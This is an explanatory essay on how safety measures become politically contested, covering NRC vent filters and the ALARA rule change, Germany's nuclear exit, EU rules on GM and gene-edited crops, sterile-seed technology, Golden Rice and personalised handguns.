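The United States had 31 reactors with containments similar to those at Fukushima in Japan, where three cores melted in March 2011. A year later the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered their owners to install reliable vents but did not require filters. Its staff then considered four options: keep the order as it was, require vents that would still work after a core melted, add filters, or set a performance standard and let each plant choose how to meet it (NRC 2012). The staff recommended filters. The industry and the NRC's own advisory committee preferred the performance standard, which the staff thought would take too long (*NRC Staff Recommends Filters for BWR Mark I and II Vents*, Michele Kearney's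 Nuclear Wire, 2013).

In March 2013 the commissioners required the stronger vents but voted 3–2 to put off a decision on filters, according to National Geographic's *U.S. Nuclear Regulators Defer Decision on Vent Filters*. They dropped the filter proposal in August 2015 by a vote of 3–1. The industry argued in NEI Nuclear Notes' *NRC Vote Eliminates Need for External Containment Filters* (2015) that adding water to a damaged reactor would both cool the core and protect the containment.

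Wald (2013) reported in *N.R.C. Votes for Upgrades to Some Reactor Vents* that the NRC staff agreed filters failed the usual cost-benefit test but wanted them anyway because the risk estimates were so uncertain. Under the NRC's rules, a new requirement for an existing plant must bring a substantial safety gain that justifies its cost, unless the plant would otherwise fall short of "adequate protection". Suppose a filter costs $15 million, the yearly chance of an accident in which it would help is 1 in 100,000, and it would then prevent $10 billion of damage. Over 25 years the expected benefit is $2.5 million, so the filter fails the test. If the true chance is ten times higher, the filter passes. After the three meltdowns at Fukushima, the staff had some reason to distrust low estimates.

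Party politics does not explain the 2013 vote well. Common Dreams' *Nuclear Regulator Majority Vote Disregards Agency Staff Safety Recommendation* (2013) reports that the chairwoman, Allison Macfarlane, voted to order filters and that William Ostendorff supported filters through a slower process. Macfarlane was a Democrat and Ostendorff a Republican, and the majority against them was two Democrats and a Republican.

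The cost-benefit rule explains more. Sweden's government had set a limit on how much radioactivity an accident could release and made plants meet it, so a low probability of an accident was no reason to leave out the filter. The NRC had to multiply the damage by the probability. A country's choice between these tests is political, but not necessarily partisan.

### How Germany closed its reactors

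Germany went further than fitting filters and eventually removed the reactors.

| Year | Federal government | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Social Democrats and Greens | Banned new plants and gave each existing reactor a remaining quota of electricity, based on about 32 years of operation |
| 2010 | Christian Democrats and Free Democrats | Extended operation by an average of 12 years |
| 2011 | Christian Democrats and Free Democrats | Closed eight of the 17 reactors and set closing dates for the rest, with the last in 2022 |
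| 2022 | Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats | Let the last three reactors run until 15 April 2023 because of the gas shortage after Russia invaded Ukraine |

The first two decisions follow party lines, but the third does not. Angela Merkel, the Christian Democratic chancellor, suspended the 2010 extension three days after the Fukushima accident began. Later that month her party lost the state of Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed for 58 years, and a Green became the state's premier. In June parliament approved the new closing dates by 513 votes to 79. Most of the votes against came from the Left party, which wanted to close the reactors sooner.

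Merkel said that an accident in a country as technically advanced as Japan had changed her view of the risk. But German engineers had learned little from Fukushima about their own reactors, which did not face tsunamis. The government's safety advisers found those reactors better protected against flooding and power cuts than the Japanese plant. Cost does not explain the closure well either, because the owners had already paid for the plants and wanted to keep them. France and Britain kept their reactors after the same accident. Germany, unlike them, had a mass movement and an established party that wanted closure, and an existing law that provided for it. Ideological coding had built up that opposition over 30 years, but by 2011 Merkel's own voters were also turning against nuclear power, so the final decision was closer to a national consensus than to a partisan victory.

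### What the closures cost

In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019), Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated what the closures after Fukushima cost. They used hourly records of power plant operation and a machine-learning model to predict how much electricity each plant would have produced if the closed reactors had kept running. They then estimated the extra pollution from plants that had to produce more, and the resulting deaths. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost output. The cost came to about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths due to air pollution. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes their figure of 1,100 excess deaths a year, which implies a value of roughly $8 million per death. Even the largest estimates of the savings from avoided accidents and waste were far below $12 billion.

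The published version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), puts the cost lower, at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of it still comes from air pollution, and the closures still seem worthwhile only if policymakers greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident.

If the reactors had kept running, Germany's new wind and solar farms could have displaced more coal. Defenders of the exit reply that renewable energy replaced the reactors, and between 2010 and 2019 renewable output did more than double while coal generation fell by about a third. But this counters the estimate only if Germany built those farms because it was closing reactors. That may be partly true, since the exit strengthened political support for renewables. However, the government had already set its target of 35% renewable electricity by 2020 when it extended the reactors' lives in 2010, and it kept the target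 when it reversed the extension.

Another objection is that nobody knows the probability of a severe accident well enough to put a price on the risk. The NRC's staff used much the same argument to support filters. But a filter costs millions of dollars once, while closing the reactors cost billions of euros every year, so uncertainty about accidents is a much weaker argument for closing the reactors than for filtering their vents. The closures seem to have caused hundreds of deaths a year or more, though the exact number is unreliable.

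### Nuclear power as a climate remedy

As concern about climate change grew, some environmentalists reconsidered nuclear power. In 2013 James Hansen and three other well-known climate scientists wrote an open letter urging environmental groups to support new reactors. The Democratic platform of 2020 endorsed nuclear power for the first time in almost half a century. In 2022 California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law allowing the state's last nuclear plant, Diablo Canyon, to stay open up to five years past its planned closure.

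In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which cut licensing fees for developers of new reactor designs and required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. The Senate approved it by 88 to 2. Edward Markey, who as a congressman had pressed the NRC to require filters, was one of the two opponents. The act was part of a bill that also renewed grants for fire departments, so the vote overstates support for nuclear power. But the House had passed a separate nuclear bill by 365 to 36 that February, which is strong evidence of support in both parties.

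Voters are more divided by party than legislators are. In a Pew Research Center survey from spring 2025, 69% of Republicans and 52% of Democrats favoured building more nuclear plants. Overall support had risen from 43% in 2020 to 59%, with gains in both parties. Nuclear power has therefore been only partly recoded, because many Democrats have stopped opposing it but Republicans still favour it more. Democrats gained a reason to accept reactors while Republicans kept theirs, whereas Tesla lost its Democratic buyers and gained few Republican ones.

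### The linear no-threshold model and ALARA

In May 2025 President Trump signed executive orders intended to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. One of them directed the NRC to reconsider two principles behind its radiation limits.

High doses of radiation clearly raise the risk of cancer, roughly in proportion to the dose. Under the *linear no-threshold model* (LNT), regulators assume this proportion holds down to zero, so half the dose brings half the risk and no dose is completely safe. By a common estimate, 10 rem (a unit of radiation dose) adds about half a percentage point to a person's chance of dying of cancer. One rem would then add 0.05 points, and the annual limit for the public, 0.1 rem, would add 0.005. About 20% of Americans die of cancer anyway, so such small increases are almost impossible to observe.

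The second principle is that doses should be *as low as reasonably achievable* (ALARA). If every dose carries some risk, a plant must reduce doses below the legal limit wherever this is reasonable. What is reasonable is supposed to depend partly on cost, but critics say companies and inspectors often aim for the lowest dose possible. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (McDermott, 2026) reports an example from Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements. A worker in a full protective suit and respirator moves more slowly and may suffer heat stress, which could do more harm than a little radiation.

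*NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Trump's order said LNT and ALARA "lack sound scientific basis". In its proposed rule of July 2026, the NRC rejected that claim about LNT but agreed that ALARA causes problems. It kept LNT because no alternative was ready for use, and it declined to set limits below which radiation would count as harmless. According to one analysis that the NRC cites, any such threshold for cancer would be no higher than 1 rem, which is below the 5 rem that workers may receive each year. But the commission proposed to remove ALARA from its rules. It had refused petitions to do this in 2021, explaining that ALARA required only reasonable measures. It still describes ALARA that way, but now says that a clarification would not be enough to change how people apply it.

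Under the replacement, called a graded approach, precautions would depend on the expected dose. Zhang explains that companies would have to train workers who may receive more than 0.1 rem a year and monitor those who may receive more than 0.5. Below 5 rem, companies could decline further protection that costs too much. One example of a reasonable limit is $5,200 for each rem avoided per person. At that rate, a shield that spared ten workers 1 rem each would be worth up to $52,000. The main dose limits would stay the same, although companies could apply for exceptions. The NRC would also raise its threshold for airborne releases from 0.01 to 0.025 rem a year, measured by the dose to a hypothetical neighbour.

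The NRC expects the rule to save the industry about $9.5 million a year. That is an average of at most about $100,000 for each of the country's roughly 94 reactors, and less if hospitals and other users of radioactive material share the savings. New reactors cost billions, so these savings alone would do little to quadruple nuclear capacity. The NRC says it could not quantify some benefits, and simpler rules may help designers of new reactors more than owners of old ones.

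As of September, the NRC planned to publish the final rule on 17 February 2027, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). That is almost three months after the deadline in Trump's order. The Energy Department has already dropped ALARA for the reactors it oversees, without asking for public comment.

### Whether the standards are becoming partisan

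Politicians and campaigners have already divided largely by party. In *Comments of the Attorneys General of Illinois, California, New Mexico, Washington, Colorado* (2026), eleven state attorneys general, all Democrats, asked the NRC to withdraw the proposal. California's attorney general described it as part of the Trump administration's "continued efforts to weaken" nuclear safety. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) calls Trump's order one of a series of attacks on science. In *Comments Supporting Replacement of ALARA and Further Review of Radiation Dose Limits* (2026), the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, supports the change and asks for an independent review of LNT.

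The dispute has also spread beyond specialists. The attorneys general counted more than 1,750 public comments in 45 days, compared with 173 in 120 days on a major reactor licensing rule that the NRC proposed in 2024. The White House is now more involved in the NRC's decisions. Trump dismissed a Democratic commissioner in June 2025, and NRC (2026) told state radiation officials that its rules must now go through White House review. The agency once settled such questions with little public attention, but it is now carrying out a president's order, so even people who know nothing about radiation can tell which side proposed the change.

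But much of the disagreement is still technical. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, has complained that ALARA too often becomes an effort to minimise doses at any cost. Katy Huff, who ran the Energy Department's nuclear office under President Biden, told McDermott that clearer rules would help, though she had expected the NRC to define "reasonable" rather than scrap the principle. Higley likes parts of the proposal but thinks that without ALARA the United States may need to lower its limit for workers towards the international recommendation of 2 rem a year. Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) opposes the rule, and the former officials behind it include appointees of both parties. Illinois, one of the eleven states, said it still supports building new reactors.

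Politicians are treating the standards as partisan, but engineers mostly are not, and most of the public has probably never heard of ALARA. Democrats' objections have not yet turned into opposition to nuclear power itself. That could change if voters come to believe new reactors are less safe because of who wrote the rules for them.

The effect on workers will be easier to measure. Workers with a measurable dose received an average of about 0.16 rem in 2024, far below the limit of 5 rem. The NRC and the industry expect doses to stay low without ALARA, partly because work in areas of high radiation is slow and expensive. If the average rises at existing plants after the rule takes effect, ALARA was probably reducing doses more than they thought.

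## Genetically modified crops: labels, bans and a rejected containment technique

Some opponents of nuclear power supported better safety devices while they waited for the reactors to close. European opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops also won strict safeguards, but many opposed a technique that might have stopped modified genes from spreading, one of the dangers they had warned about.

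Scientists make a GM crop by inserting or altering genes in the laboratory. The first that farmers planted widely, from 1996, either tolerated a weedkiller or produced their own insecticide. Critics feared that the crops would be unsafe to eat and that pollen or spilled seed would spread the new genes to other fields and wild plants. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences reviewed about 900 publications and found no good evidence that approved GM foods were riskier to eat than ordinary ones. The new genes do sometimes spread, though how much this matters depends on the gene and the place.

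### Why Europe turned against GM food

After ministers had spent years calling beef safe, the British government admitted in March 1996 that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. That autumn ships from the United States brought soya beans that Monsanto, an American chemical company, had modified to tolerate its own weedkiller. Exporters had mixed them with ordinary beans, so shoppers could not avoid them. Greenpeace and other environmental groups protested, as did small farmers in France who resented American agribusiness. Officials assured the public that the beans were safe, but the beef scandal had just shown that such assurances could be wrong.

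British supermarkets began selling a labelled purée made from GM tomatoes in February 1996. It cost less than ordinary purée and at first sold well. Sales collapsed in late 1998, after a scientist said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats, and the shops soon withdrew the purée. The product, its price and its label had changed little, so what people had heard about GM food in general probably caused the collapse.

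In a 2010 European Union survey, 61% of people disagreed that GM food should be encouraged, 23% agreed, and about 70% thought GM food was fundamentally unnatural. Green parties led the opposition, but some on the right also opposed GM crops. A conservative minister from Bavaria banned the only GM maize that German farmers could grow, and Hungary's nationalist government put GM-free farming into the constitution. Europeans associated GM crops more with foreign companies than with any domestic party. The gap between parties would therefore be a poor measure of this kind of ideological coding.

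European shoppers also had little to gain from GM food. Tolerance to a weedkiller saves farmers work but doesn't benefit the people who eat the crop, so even a small suspicion was enough reason to buy something else. American shoppers had no more to gain, but they kept eating GM food.

### Unease without a party divide in the United States

Many Americans were also uneasy about GM foods. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, 39% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats said these foods were worse for health than other foods. In 2018, the partisan gap on whether humans cause climate change was 54 points.

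Unease had little effect on adoption. American farmers now plant GM varieties on more than 90% of the land they use for maize, soya and cotton. Kahan and colleagues note in *Culturally antagonistic memes and the Zika virus* that GM food bitterly divides people in France, while no sizeable cultural group in the United States is mobilised against it. They add that most Americans do not realise that about three-quarters of the food in their supermarkets contains GM ingredients. Specialist agencies had approved the crops under existing laws without requiring labels, so shoppers had few occasions to take sides. American farmers and seed companies were also making money from the crops, which would have made a ban harder to pass even if one party had wanted it.

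### Europe's safeguards

From October 1998 the European Union stopped approving new GM crops because enough national governments withheld their votes. No law provided for this moratorium. In June 1999 five of the governments said they would block approvals until there were rules on labelling and tracing. The moratorium ended in May 2004, when the European Commission approved a GM sweetcorn. The United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delay was unjustified.

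| Year of law | Safeguard | What it requires or allows |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Approval triggered by the breeding process | Companies must have a plant assessed if they made it by genetic modification, whatever its finished traits |
| 2003 | Traceability | Each business must tell the next one in the supply chain that a product is GM, and keep records for five years |
| 2003 | Labels | Sellers must label GM food, unless the GM content is accidental and at most 0.9% of an ingredient |
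| 2015 | National opt-outs | A country may ban cultivation of an approved crop for reasons such as land use or farm policy |

Seventeen countries and four regions used the opt-out in its first year. European farmers grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

The process trigger is the most disputed of these rules. Since the mid-twentieth century, breeders have exposed seeds to radiation or chemicals to cause many random mutations, then kept the plants that turned out well. European law exempts these plants because of their long safety record. Newer gene-editing tools let a breeder make one chosen change and leave the rest of the plant's DNA almost untouched. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not cover the newer methods, so a plant with one deliberate change needed a full assessment even though plants with many random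 mutations were exempt. Supporters of the process trigger argue that nobody can list every harmful trait in advance, and that a new method deserves scrutiny until people have experience with it. That argument is weaker now, after decades of use, than it was in 2001.

Europe's rejection of GM crops has mostly affected food that shoppers can identify as GM. Supermarkets avoid products that would need a GM label, but Europe imports millions of tonnes of GM soya for animal feed, and meat and milk from animals that eat it need no label. Cost also explains some of the difference, because farmers would struggle to replace the soya cheaply.

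### New rules for gene-edited plants

The EU loosened the process trigger in 2026. Its new law, the European Parliament and Council's *Plants Obtained by Certain New Genomic Techniques and Their Products* (2026), covers plants edited without adding genes from species they could not cross with. Category 1 consists of plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, with limits on the number and size of the changes. Once officials confirm that a plant meets these criteria, the law treats it like any conventional plant. The older GM rules still apply to Category 2, which covers edited plants with more complex changes, and to all plants with genes from unrelated species.

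Wikifarmer's *EU adopts new genomic technique rules, splitting gene-edited plants into two categories* reports that Category 1 plants need no risk assessment and that countries cannot opt out of growing them. Companies must label the seed and list the variety in a public database, but shops need not label the food.

Plants edited to tolerate a weedkiller or to make a known insecticide cannot enter category 1. The law's stated reason is that careless use of weedkiller-tolerant crops can breed resistant weeds and increase spraying. According to the law, this can happen regardless of the breeding technique, but tolerant crops from conventional breeding do not face the same restriction. AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) somewhat overstates the change, because the breeding method still determines which plants need checking.

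Laboratories often cannot tell an edited plant from one that acquired the same mutation by chance, which makes the old rules hard to enforce and was one practical reason for the reform. Critics cite the same difficulty as a reason to oppose it, and the consumer group SAFE told AgNavigator that the law would create "invisible and undetectable" plants. Other campaigners fear that organic farmers will be unable to keep edited crops out of their harvests, and that patents on the new plants will strengthen the largest seed companies.

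According to the European Commission, the law has been in force since 16 July 2026, but breeders must follow the older GM rules until 17 July 2028. The Commission spent the autumn preparing the detailed procedures. Two lawsuits could still overturn the law. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports that in September the EU courts published one case brought by the Slovak government and another by a group led by a German organic breeding association.

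The dispute only partly follows left-right lines. When the European Parliament first backed the proposal in February 2024, by 307 votes to 263, most of the centre right supported it and the Greens opposed it. *Review 606*, published by the anti-GM campaign group GMWatch, links the industry's recent success to Brexit and the rise of the far right. But 300 organisations supported the lawsuit brought by Slovakia's government, a coalition led by Robert Fico that includes nationalists.

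### What happened when Vermont labelled GM food

Many American scientific bodies opposed compulsory labels because they expected shoppers to read them as warnings. Vermont tested this expectation on 1 July 2016, when it became the only state to require a label saying "produced with genetic engineering" or something similar. According to IFT, a professional body for food scientists, a federal law replaced the requirement after 27 days, although labelled packets stayed on the shelves for months.

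Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, compared surveys from Vermont and the rest of the country, with 7,871 responses in all. Interviewers telephoned people in Vermont and asked how strongly they supported or opposed GM food. People in the national survey answered online how concerned they were that GM food was a health hazard. Both surveys used a scale from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more opposition or concern. The researchers measured how the difference between Vermont and national scores changed once labels appeared, so that a constant effect of the different questions would cancel out.

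| Survey | Vermont | Rest of the country | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 | 0.55 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 | 0.44 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 | 0.85 |
| November 2016 (after labels) | 3.47 | 3.36 | 0.11 |
| March 2017 (after labels) | 3.72 | 3.19 | 0.53 |

On average, opposition in Vermont fell by 0.28 points, or about 7%, relative to the rest of the country. Adjusting for age, education, party and other characteristics hardly changed this estimate. Kolodinsky and Lusk's headline figure, a 19% fall, comes from a model with separate trends for Vermont and the rest of the country. Opposition in Vermont had been rising before the labels, and the model's estimate that the labels caused a 0.59-point fall rests on the assumption that opposition would have kept rising without them.

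The survey averages show that much of the fall depends on the unusually high score in March 2016, when the US Senate was debating a bill to override Vermont's law. By March 2017 the difference between Vermont and the rest of the country was almost the same as it had been three years earlier. With only one state and two surveys after the change, a passing event in Vermont could easily be mistaken for an effect of labels.

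The study is therefore weak evidence that labels reassure people, but reasonable evidence that a plain label did not cause the alarm its opponents predicted. Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest that labels may give shoppers a sense of control. European shoppers have had little chance to react the same way, because supermarkets there removed most products that would have carried a label.

### How sterile seed would have worked

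In March 1998 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) and Delta and Pine Land, a cotton seed company, received a patent on a way to make a crop's seeds sterile. A farmer would harvest a normal crop from purchased seed, but seed saved from that harvest would not germinate. Campaigners at the Rural Advancement Foundation International (RAFI), later renamed ETC Group, called it "terminator" technology.

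In *How the Terminator Terminates*, the biologist Martha Crouch (1998) explains the design using cotton. Engineers add a gene for a toxin that kills the plant embryo and attach it to a genetic switch that turns on only when a seed is nearly ripe. By then the cotton fibre and seed oil have formed, so the farmer can still sell them. But with this gene alone, the company could never breed enough seed to sell, so the engineers block the toxin gene by placing a piece of DNA between it and the switch.

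Two more genes control when that block comes out. One makes an enzyme that cuts out the blocking DNA, and the other makes a protein that stops the plant from producing the enzyme. While the company multiplies its seed, the protein keeps the block in place, so every generation is fertile. Just before sale, the company soaks the seed in the antibiotic tetracycline, which disables the protein. The plant then makes the enzyme, which cuts out the block. The farmer's crop grows normally until its seeds are almost ripe, and then the toxin kills their embryos.

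This could also have limited gene escape. If a treated plant's pollen reached a wild relative, the resulting seed would die and the new genes would spread no further. Spilled seed would not grow the next year either. The USDA described limiting gene escape as one of the invention's main purposes. It also said at length that seed companies would invest more if farmers had to buy new seed each year, and Crouch thought this was probably the main incentive.

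### The case against sterile seed

The strongest technical objection was that the system would leave some plants fertile. In *Consequences of the Use of the New Technology* (1999), a Convention on Biological Diversity paper for governments that had signed the treaty, the plant scientist Richard Jefferson and four colleagues reported that enzymes of this kind often cut only 90–95% of their targets. If each failure left one plant fertile, a field of 100,000 plants would contain 5,000 to 10,000 that could still spread the modified genes. The antibiotic might also fail to reach some embryos, or a plant might silence the added genes, and either failure would leave the plant fertile.

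Where the system did work, pollen from the crop could harm neighbouring farmers. Seed that it fertilised in their fields would look healthy, and they would discover that it would not grow only after sowing it. The USDA accepted that the 1998 design was unsuitable for crops that spread pollen widely and proposed it for cotton, soya and wheat, which mostly pollinate themselves. But those crops needed containment least, because they are less likely to pass genes to other plants. In rice and wheat, well under 1% of seeds usually come from a neighbour's pollen, while in oilseed rape such crossing is common. Crouch also asked how seeds containing the toxin would affect the birds, insects and soil organisms that eat them, although the patent described the recommended toxin as harmless to anything but plants.

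The economic objections applied even if the device worked. Unlike a patent, which expires and covers a particular invention, sterility is permanent and prevents farmers from reproducing the whole plant, including traits that generations of farmers had bred into it. Farmers in poor countries often save seed and cross bought varieties with local ones, which keeps crops diverse and suited to local conditions. They could do neither with sterile plants. If a country came to rely on a few suppliers, a war or disaster that cut off deliveries could leave its farmers with nothing to plant, even if they had grain in store.

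The USDA replied that nobody would have to buy the seed, and that many farmers already bought new hybrid maize every year. But second-generation hybrid seed still grows, though less well, and breeders can use it. Jefferson and colleagues also doubted that farmers would always have a free choice, because a few companies were buying up the seed industry, public plant breeding was shrinking, and some governments lent money only to farmers who adopted a set package of seed and chemicals. But they thought RAFI's warning that farmers might lose the ability to save seed by 2000 was greatly exaggerated, because companies were unlikely to offer such seed to the poorest farmers, who could not pay for it.

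These are good reasons for having opposed the 1998 design, but weaker reasons for opposing all research into biological containment. Jefferson and colleagues thought a reliable version might substantially reduce the spread of modified genes, though only greenhouse and field tests could confirm this. They also described an alternative that would delete or switch off only the added trait in the next generation, leaving farmers with fertile seed. RAFI attacked this approach too, grouping such methods as "Traitor" technologies in ETC Group's *Terminator Terminated?* (1999). Ideological coding may have contributed to that reaction, but the objection to corporate control still applied, because a farmer might have had to buy a company's chemical to turn the trait back on.

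### Monsanto's pledge and the 2000 decision

Monsanto became the campaign's main target because it had agreed in 1998 to merge with Delta and Pine Land. That October, an international network of public crop research centres promised to keep sterility genes out of its varieties. The Rockefeller Foundation had funded much agricultural research in poor countries, and in June 1999 its president, Gordon Conway, urged Monsanto's board to give up the technology.

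On 4 October, Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro (1999), promised in *Open Letter From Monsanto CEO Robert B. Shapiro* not to commercialise any method that made seed sterile, but kept open the option of switching off single traits. Monsanto gave up little, because it did not yet own the patent and Shapiro thought a product was at least five years away, if the technique worked at all. In explaining the promise, Graham (2001), in *Learning from the "Terminator" debacle*, gives most weight to Conway's rebuke and adds that the controversy was hurting the company's share price.

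In May 2000 the member countries of the Convention on Biological Diversity recommended that governments approve no field tests of sterile-seed technologies until scientific data could justify them, and no commercial use until further studies had shown it to be safe and beneficial. The same decision asked for research into whether sterile seed could limit the spread of genes. Greenhouse experiments could supply some of that evidence, but they could not show how often the technique would fail in a real field, so the recommendation made it hard to test whether the technique worked for containment.

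The recommendation was not binding, and ETC Group (2000) complained about this at the time. The United States had never joined the convention, and in 2001 the USDA licensed the patent to Delta and Pine Land, according to RAFI's *USDA Says Yes to Terminator* (2001). The convention's members kept the recommendation in 2006. Monsanto bought Delta and Pine Land in 2007, but no company has sold sterile seed of this kind.

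As with solar geoengineering, much of the opposition to sterile seed came from people who took the underlying danger seriously. The cases differ because the sterility that contained the genes also forced farmers to buy new seed, so people could conclude, without misunderstanding the technology, that it would give seed companies more power.

### Golden Rice

Golden Rice gave companies much less control over farmers, but campaigners still opposed it. The rice is genetically modified to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Lack of the vitamin blinds an estimated 250,000 to 500,000 children a year. The developers arranged free licences for small farmers, who may save and replant the seed. Greenpeace and other opponents argued that the rice would open the way for other GM crops, and that varied diets and vitamin capsules were better remedies. Capsules and fortified foods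 had helped. In the Philippines, without Golden Rice, the share of young children with the deficiency fell from about 40% in 2003 to 15% in 2008.

Technical problems as well as politics delayed Golden Rice. The first version, from 2000, contained too little beta-carotene to help much, and researchers needed five more years to produce one with about 20 times as much. They then had to cross it into varieties that Asian farmers grow. The line they first chose yielded less than ordinary rice in field trials, so they switched to another around 2014. Protesters had destroyed a trial plot in the Philippines in 2013, but that doesn't explain the low yield in the other plots. Strict GM rules also added years of testing and paperwork.

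In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve Golden Rice for commercial growing. In April 2024 its Court of Appeals revoked the permit in a case brought by farmers and environmental groups, according to PhilRice, the state institute that developed the local variety. The court relied on the precautionary principle and found too little agreement that the rice was safe. Its ruling also stopped an insect-resistant GM aubergine, which has a different modification and purpose. PhilRice appealed, and the Supreme Court was still reviewing the case in December 2025, according to Manila Bulletin (2025).

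## Personalised handguns: a built-in safety device that became a political symbol

Only an authorised person can fire a personalised handgun, often called a smart gun. Like the opponents of Golden Rice, many American gun owners feared the new product partly because of what might follow it. Under a 2002 New Jersey law, the arrival of one such gun at any American dealer could lead to a ban on selling ordinary handguns in the state.

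### How a smart gun works and whom it could protect

A smart gun stays locked until its electronics recognise the user. Three models were on sale in the United States by June 2026, according to the Maryland Handgun Roster Board's *Status of Personalized Handgun Technology* (2026). The Board decides which handguns dealers in Maryland may sell.

| Gun | How it recognises the user | Lowest price |
|---|---|---|
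| Biofire Smart Gun | Fingerprint or face | $1,499 |
| Lodestar LNK9 | Fingerprint, PIN code and Bluetooth | $995 |
| Free State Firearms Sentry | Radio chip in a ring | $1,895 |

In *Biofire's Fire-By-Wire 9mm Smart Gun*, Luke C. describes the Biofire's two sensors, a fingerprint reader in the grip and an infrared face scanner at the back of the slide. Whichever finds a match first unlocks the gun, which stays unlocked until the user puts it down. An owner can register up to five people. The Sentry recognises only the ring, so anyone wearing it can fire the gun.

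These locks could not prevent most American gun deaths. Of roughly 47,000 in 2023, about 27,000 were suicides and 18,000 were homicides, and the lock does not stop the gun's owner from firing it. It could stop a small child who finds a loaded gun, a teenager who takes a parent's gun to attempt suicide, or a thief who cannot bypass it. Cassandra Crifasi, a public health researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Marketplace (2019) that the benefit would mostly be among people who could not buy a gun themselves. The campaign site Smoking Gun counted at least 156 unintentional shootings by children in the first seven months of 2024, with 56 deaths (*Biofire Ships First Smart Guns to Customers*, 2024). Several hundred Americans under 18 also kill themselves with guns each year, usually a relative's. Any benefit would come slowly, because Americans already own around 400 million ordinary guns.

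### Smith & Wesson's agreement and the boycott

In the late 1990s dozens of cities sued gun makers over the costs of gun violence. On 17 March 2000 Smith & Wesson, then the largest American handgun maker, reached an agreement with the Clinton administration to escape the lawsuits. According to the federal housing department's summary, *Agreement Between Smith & Wesson and the Departments of the Treasury*, the company would spend 2% of its yearly gun revenue on developing smart guns and put the technology in all new models within 36 months.

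Most of the agreement was not about smart guns. Authorised dealers would have to stop selling large magazines and semiautomatic assault weapons, and sell only to people who had passed a safety course. Anyone buying several handguns could take one home but would have to wait 14 days for the rest. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, said these rules would cover every gun in the shop, whoever made it. In NRA-ILA's *NRA Condemns Smith & Wesson Sell-Out* (2000), the NRA's chief lobbyist called the deal "a futile act of craven self-interest".

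Gun owners boycotted Smith & Wesson. A spokesman quoted in the Associated Press's *Smith & Wesson bites the bullet* said sales fell by roughly half, while HuffPost's *Smith & Wesson Broke Clinton-Era Gun Safety Pledge To Boost Profits* puts the drop at 40%. In May 2001 the British owner sold the company for $15 million, after paying $112.5 million in 1987.

The boycott caused only part of this. Gun sales were falling across the country, according to ABC News' *Falling Sales Concern Gun Industry*, and the buyer paid less because it also took on the company's remaining lawsuits. But a general slump doesn't explain why a rival, Sturm, Ruger, overtook Smith & Wesson in handgun sales in the summer of 2000.

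The boycott is poor evidence that gun owners disliked the device itself. Violence Policy Center's *Smith & Wesson “Clarification” of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker* points out that the company had already been developing smart guns and supplying trigger locks before the agreement. Neither had provoked a boycott on this scale. In 2000 the company added a public bargain with a Democratic president in an election year and sales rules that dealers hated, and the boycott can't show which mattered more. The new owner, Saf-T-Hammer, made trigger locks and planned to add them to the company's range, and Smith & Wesson recovered within a few years.

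George W. Bush's administration abandoned the agreement with Smith & Wesson, and the company never sold a smart gun, although it had a working prototype in 2000, according to Smoking Gun's *The Smith & Wesson Agreement*. Other gun makers had treated the company as "something of a pariah", a political scientist said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Gunmakers not about to run up white flag*. They had good reason to avoid a similar deal, and perhaps the technology too. In 2026 the Maryland Handgun Roster Board knew of no major manufacturer with public plans for a smart gun.

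### How New Jersey's law gave people a reason to stop a sale

New Jersey's legislators wanted to encourage manufacturers by guaranteeing them customers. Their 2002 law, *Chapter 130*, required the attorney general to report every six months on whether a personalised handgun was available. One counted as available once a manufacturer had delivered a single production model to a dealer in any state and the attorney general had found that it met the legal definition and normal reliability standards.

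Two years after a positive report, the state police would begin compiling a list of approved smart guns, which could take up to six months. About six months after that, the only handguns New Jersey dealers could sell would be approved smart guns and antiques, with exemptions for the police, the armed forces and competitive shooters.

A shop in Maryland could therefore change what people were able to buy in New Jersey. If it had received a qualifying gun in May 2014 and New Jersey's attorney general had confirmed this at once, ordinary handguns would have disappeared from New Jersey's shops around the spring of 2017. Even a New Jersey gun owner who wanted a smart gun had a sound reason to hope that no dealer anywhere would stock one. Gun-rights supporters could act on that reason fairly easily, because putting pressure on a few small dealers took much less effort than repealing a law in a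 mostly Democratic state.

In 2014 the German company Armatix tried to sell Americans the iP1, a small-calibre pistol that fired only near a matching radio wristwatch. A California gun shop that had displayed it denied any involvement after gun owners reacted angrily. A dealer in Rockville, Maryland, received death threats after deciding to sell it, according to the gun news site The Trace (2016), and soon dropped the plan. That November New Jersey's attorney general ruled that the iP1 did not count as a personalised handgun, because anyone could fire it when it was within about 25 centimetres of the watch. Selling it therefore would not have triggered the state's requirement that dealers sell only personalised handguns.

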